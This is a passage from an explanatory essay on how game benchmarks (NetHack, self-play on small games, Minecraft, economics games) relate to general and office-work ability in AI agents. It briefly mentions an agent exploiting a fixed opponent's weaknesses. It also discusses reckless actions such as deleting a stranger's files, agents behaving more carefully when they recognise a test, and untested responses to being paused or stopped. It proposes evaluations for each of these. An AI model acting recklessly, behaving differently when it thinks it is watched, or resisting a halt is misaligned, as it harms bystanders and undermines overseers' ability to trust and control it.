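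Some of the base models' improvement after self-play may come from learning to give usable answers. Before training, Qwen3 4B Base won 17.5% of its tic-tac-toe games against Gemini 2.0 Flash, while random moves won 24.5%. After self-play, the base model averaged 59.5% across six games, but an instruction-trained model averaged 57.6% without self-play.

Liu and colleagues found evidence that the models learned more than a format. They used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning patterns in 290 games and 46,792 maths solutions. Late in training, the models worked through separate cases in 72% of games and 71% of maths solutions. Expected-value calculations carried over less well, appearing in 78% of games but only 28% of maths solutions.

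Training against a fixed opponent also improved reasoning less than self-play did, although both give practice at answering in the right form. The model trained against a fixed Gemini opponent went from winning no games to winning 62.5%. In self-play, the win rate stayed near 50% because the opponent kept improving. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model trained against Gemini had learned to exploit its opponent's weaknesses, so its rising win rate was a poor measure of how much it had learned that was useful elsewhere.

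These experiments provide little evidence about long games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3 4B Base's score to 43.4%, which was about nine-tenths of the gain from training on all three games. A hand of Kuhn poker takes only a few moves, so this training included nothing like keeping a lizard corpse for thousands of turns in NetHack.

An alternative is to train on tasks closer to real work. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning on 1,700 coding tasks raised Kimi K2.7 Code's scores on six outside benchmarks by 4.7 to 20.0 percentage points. On SWE-Marathon, where tasks take hours and are longer than any in the training, the model solved five of 20 tasks, up from one. Twenty tasks is a small sample, and the outside benchmarks also involved agentic coding, so they were more similar to the training tasks than an office job is to a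 game.

A fair comparison would train one copy of a model on games, another on maths and a third on code, then test all three on a different kind of task. Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained maths and coding models for such a comparison. The maths model improved quickly and then levelled off, while the coding model improved more slowly and unevenly, so the result can depend on when training stops. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) says that how far reinforcement learning carries over to new kinds of task "remains actively debated".

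### Good at theorems, bad at NetHack

By 2026, language models could prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, but GPT-5 averaged 4.64% progression in NetHack that year, even with a large library of skills. This suggests that NetHack does not measure general intelligence.

An agent can be good at proving theorems and bad at NetHack partly because mistakes have different consequences in the two tasks. A theorem's statement is complete from the start, and a failed attempt at a proof wastes only time. If each independent attempt has a 1% chance of success and a proof checker can recognise a correct proof, 500 attempts will produce at least one 99.3% of the time. In NetHack, an agent that avoids fatal errors in 99% of its decisions has less than a 1% chance of surviving 500 of them.

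A low NetHack score is therefore poor evidence that a model will fail at work where someone can check its answers and let it try again. The score is more relevant to work where the model must act for a long time and can't undo its mistakes. Even there, the harness may cause some of the failures, as the gap between Astra's benchmark games and its win suggests.

Strong play doesn't guarantee good office work either. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks based on its staff's work, such as designing graphics, building interactive data tools and planning research. Each model got roughly the information a new employee would get and one unaided attempt per task. Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 roughly tied for first, but Mantell and Stewart report that no model reliably met Epoch AI's standards. The leading models did best on well-defined coding and data analysis, and fell short when they had to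 design an informative experiment or interpret its results.

The eleven tasks, all from one organisation, show that a model can win a very long game with a fixed goal and still lack the judgement that a more open task requires, but they can't represent office work in general. Mantell and Stewart claim more modestly that models that do well on SpireClimb may be better prepared for computer-based work, because the test makes them operate a computer.

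### What the games leave out

**Unclear goals.** An agent in NetHack never has to decide what counts as winning. The ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games hide the goal, but each has a correct one for the agent to find. But someone who asks for "a short report on data centres" may not yet know what the report should answer. Tests can cover this with open-ended assignments graded by experienced people, as Epoch AI's tasks do. Two people should grade each piece separately, so readers can see how much the result depends on the grader's taste.

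In most work, people's interests partly overlap and partly conflict. StarCraft II opponents have opposing goals, and the four Minecraft agents shared the goal of killing the dragon, so neither case tests this mix. Games from economics can. *PLANET* (2025), a survey of planning tests, describes GAMA-Bench, in which several models play eight such games together. One is the public goods game, where players put money into a pot that grows and is then shared equally. With four players and a pot that doubles, each coin a player puts in returns half a coin to every player, so the group gains a coin but the contributor loses half of one. *SPIN-Bench* (2025) tests strategic planning and social reasoning together. The rules of a public goods game specify exactly what everyone stands to gain, so researchers also need tests with simulated customers or colleagues whose wishes the agent has to discover.

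An agent can be reckless in a game without harming anyone, and the final score may even reward it. Robbing a NetHack shopkeeper hurts no real person, and the Minecraft team's 605 deaths used up only time and computing. To test for recklessness, researchers can build a safe copy of a real system in which the fastest way to finish the job would delete a stranger's files or spend someone else's money. The test should score the damage separately from the task, so that good work can't cancel it out. It also has to be realistic, because an agent that recognises a test may behave more carefully than it would in real use.

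**Knowing when to ask or stop.** NetHack offers nobody to ask, and giving up can only lower the score. The headline of Kaneko's interview praises AlphaDefect for never abandoning a run, which is a strength in a card game and can be an expensive fault in a failing project. Asking is worthwhile when

chance of a wrong guess × cost of a wrong guess > cost of asking.

If a wrong guess would waste 20 hours, an agent that is 90% sure what its employer wants should still ask, because the expected loss from guessing is two hours and a question might take five minutes. A test of this judgment needs some tasks that lack an essential fact and others that lack only a trivial one, and it should count needless questions as well as bad guesses.

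Researchers need to test separately whether an agent stops when it should, using impossible tasks and instructions to halt that arrive halfway through a task. In the Minecraft run, Faldor and colleagues could pause or stop their agents at any time but never had cause to, so the run gives no evidence of how the agents would have responded to being paused or stopped.
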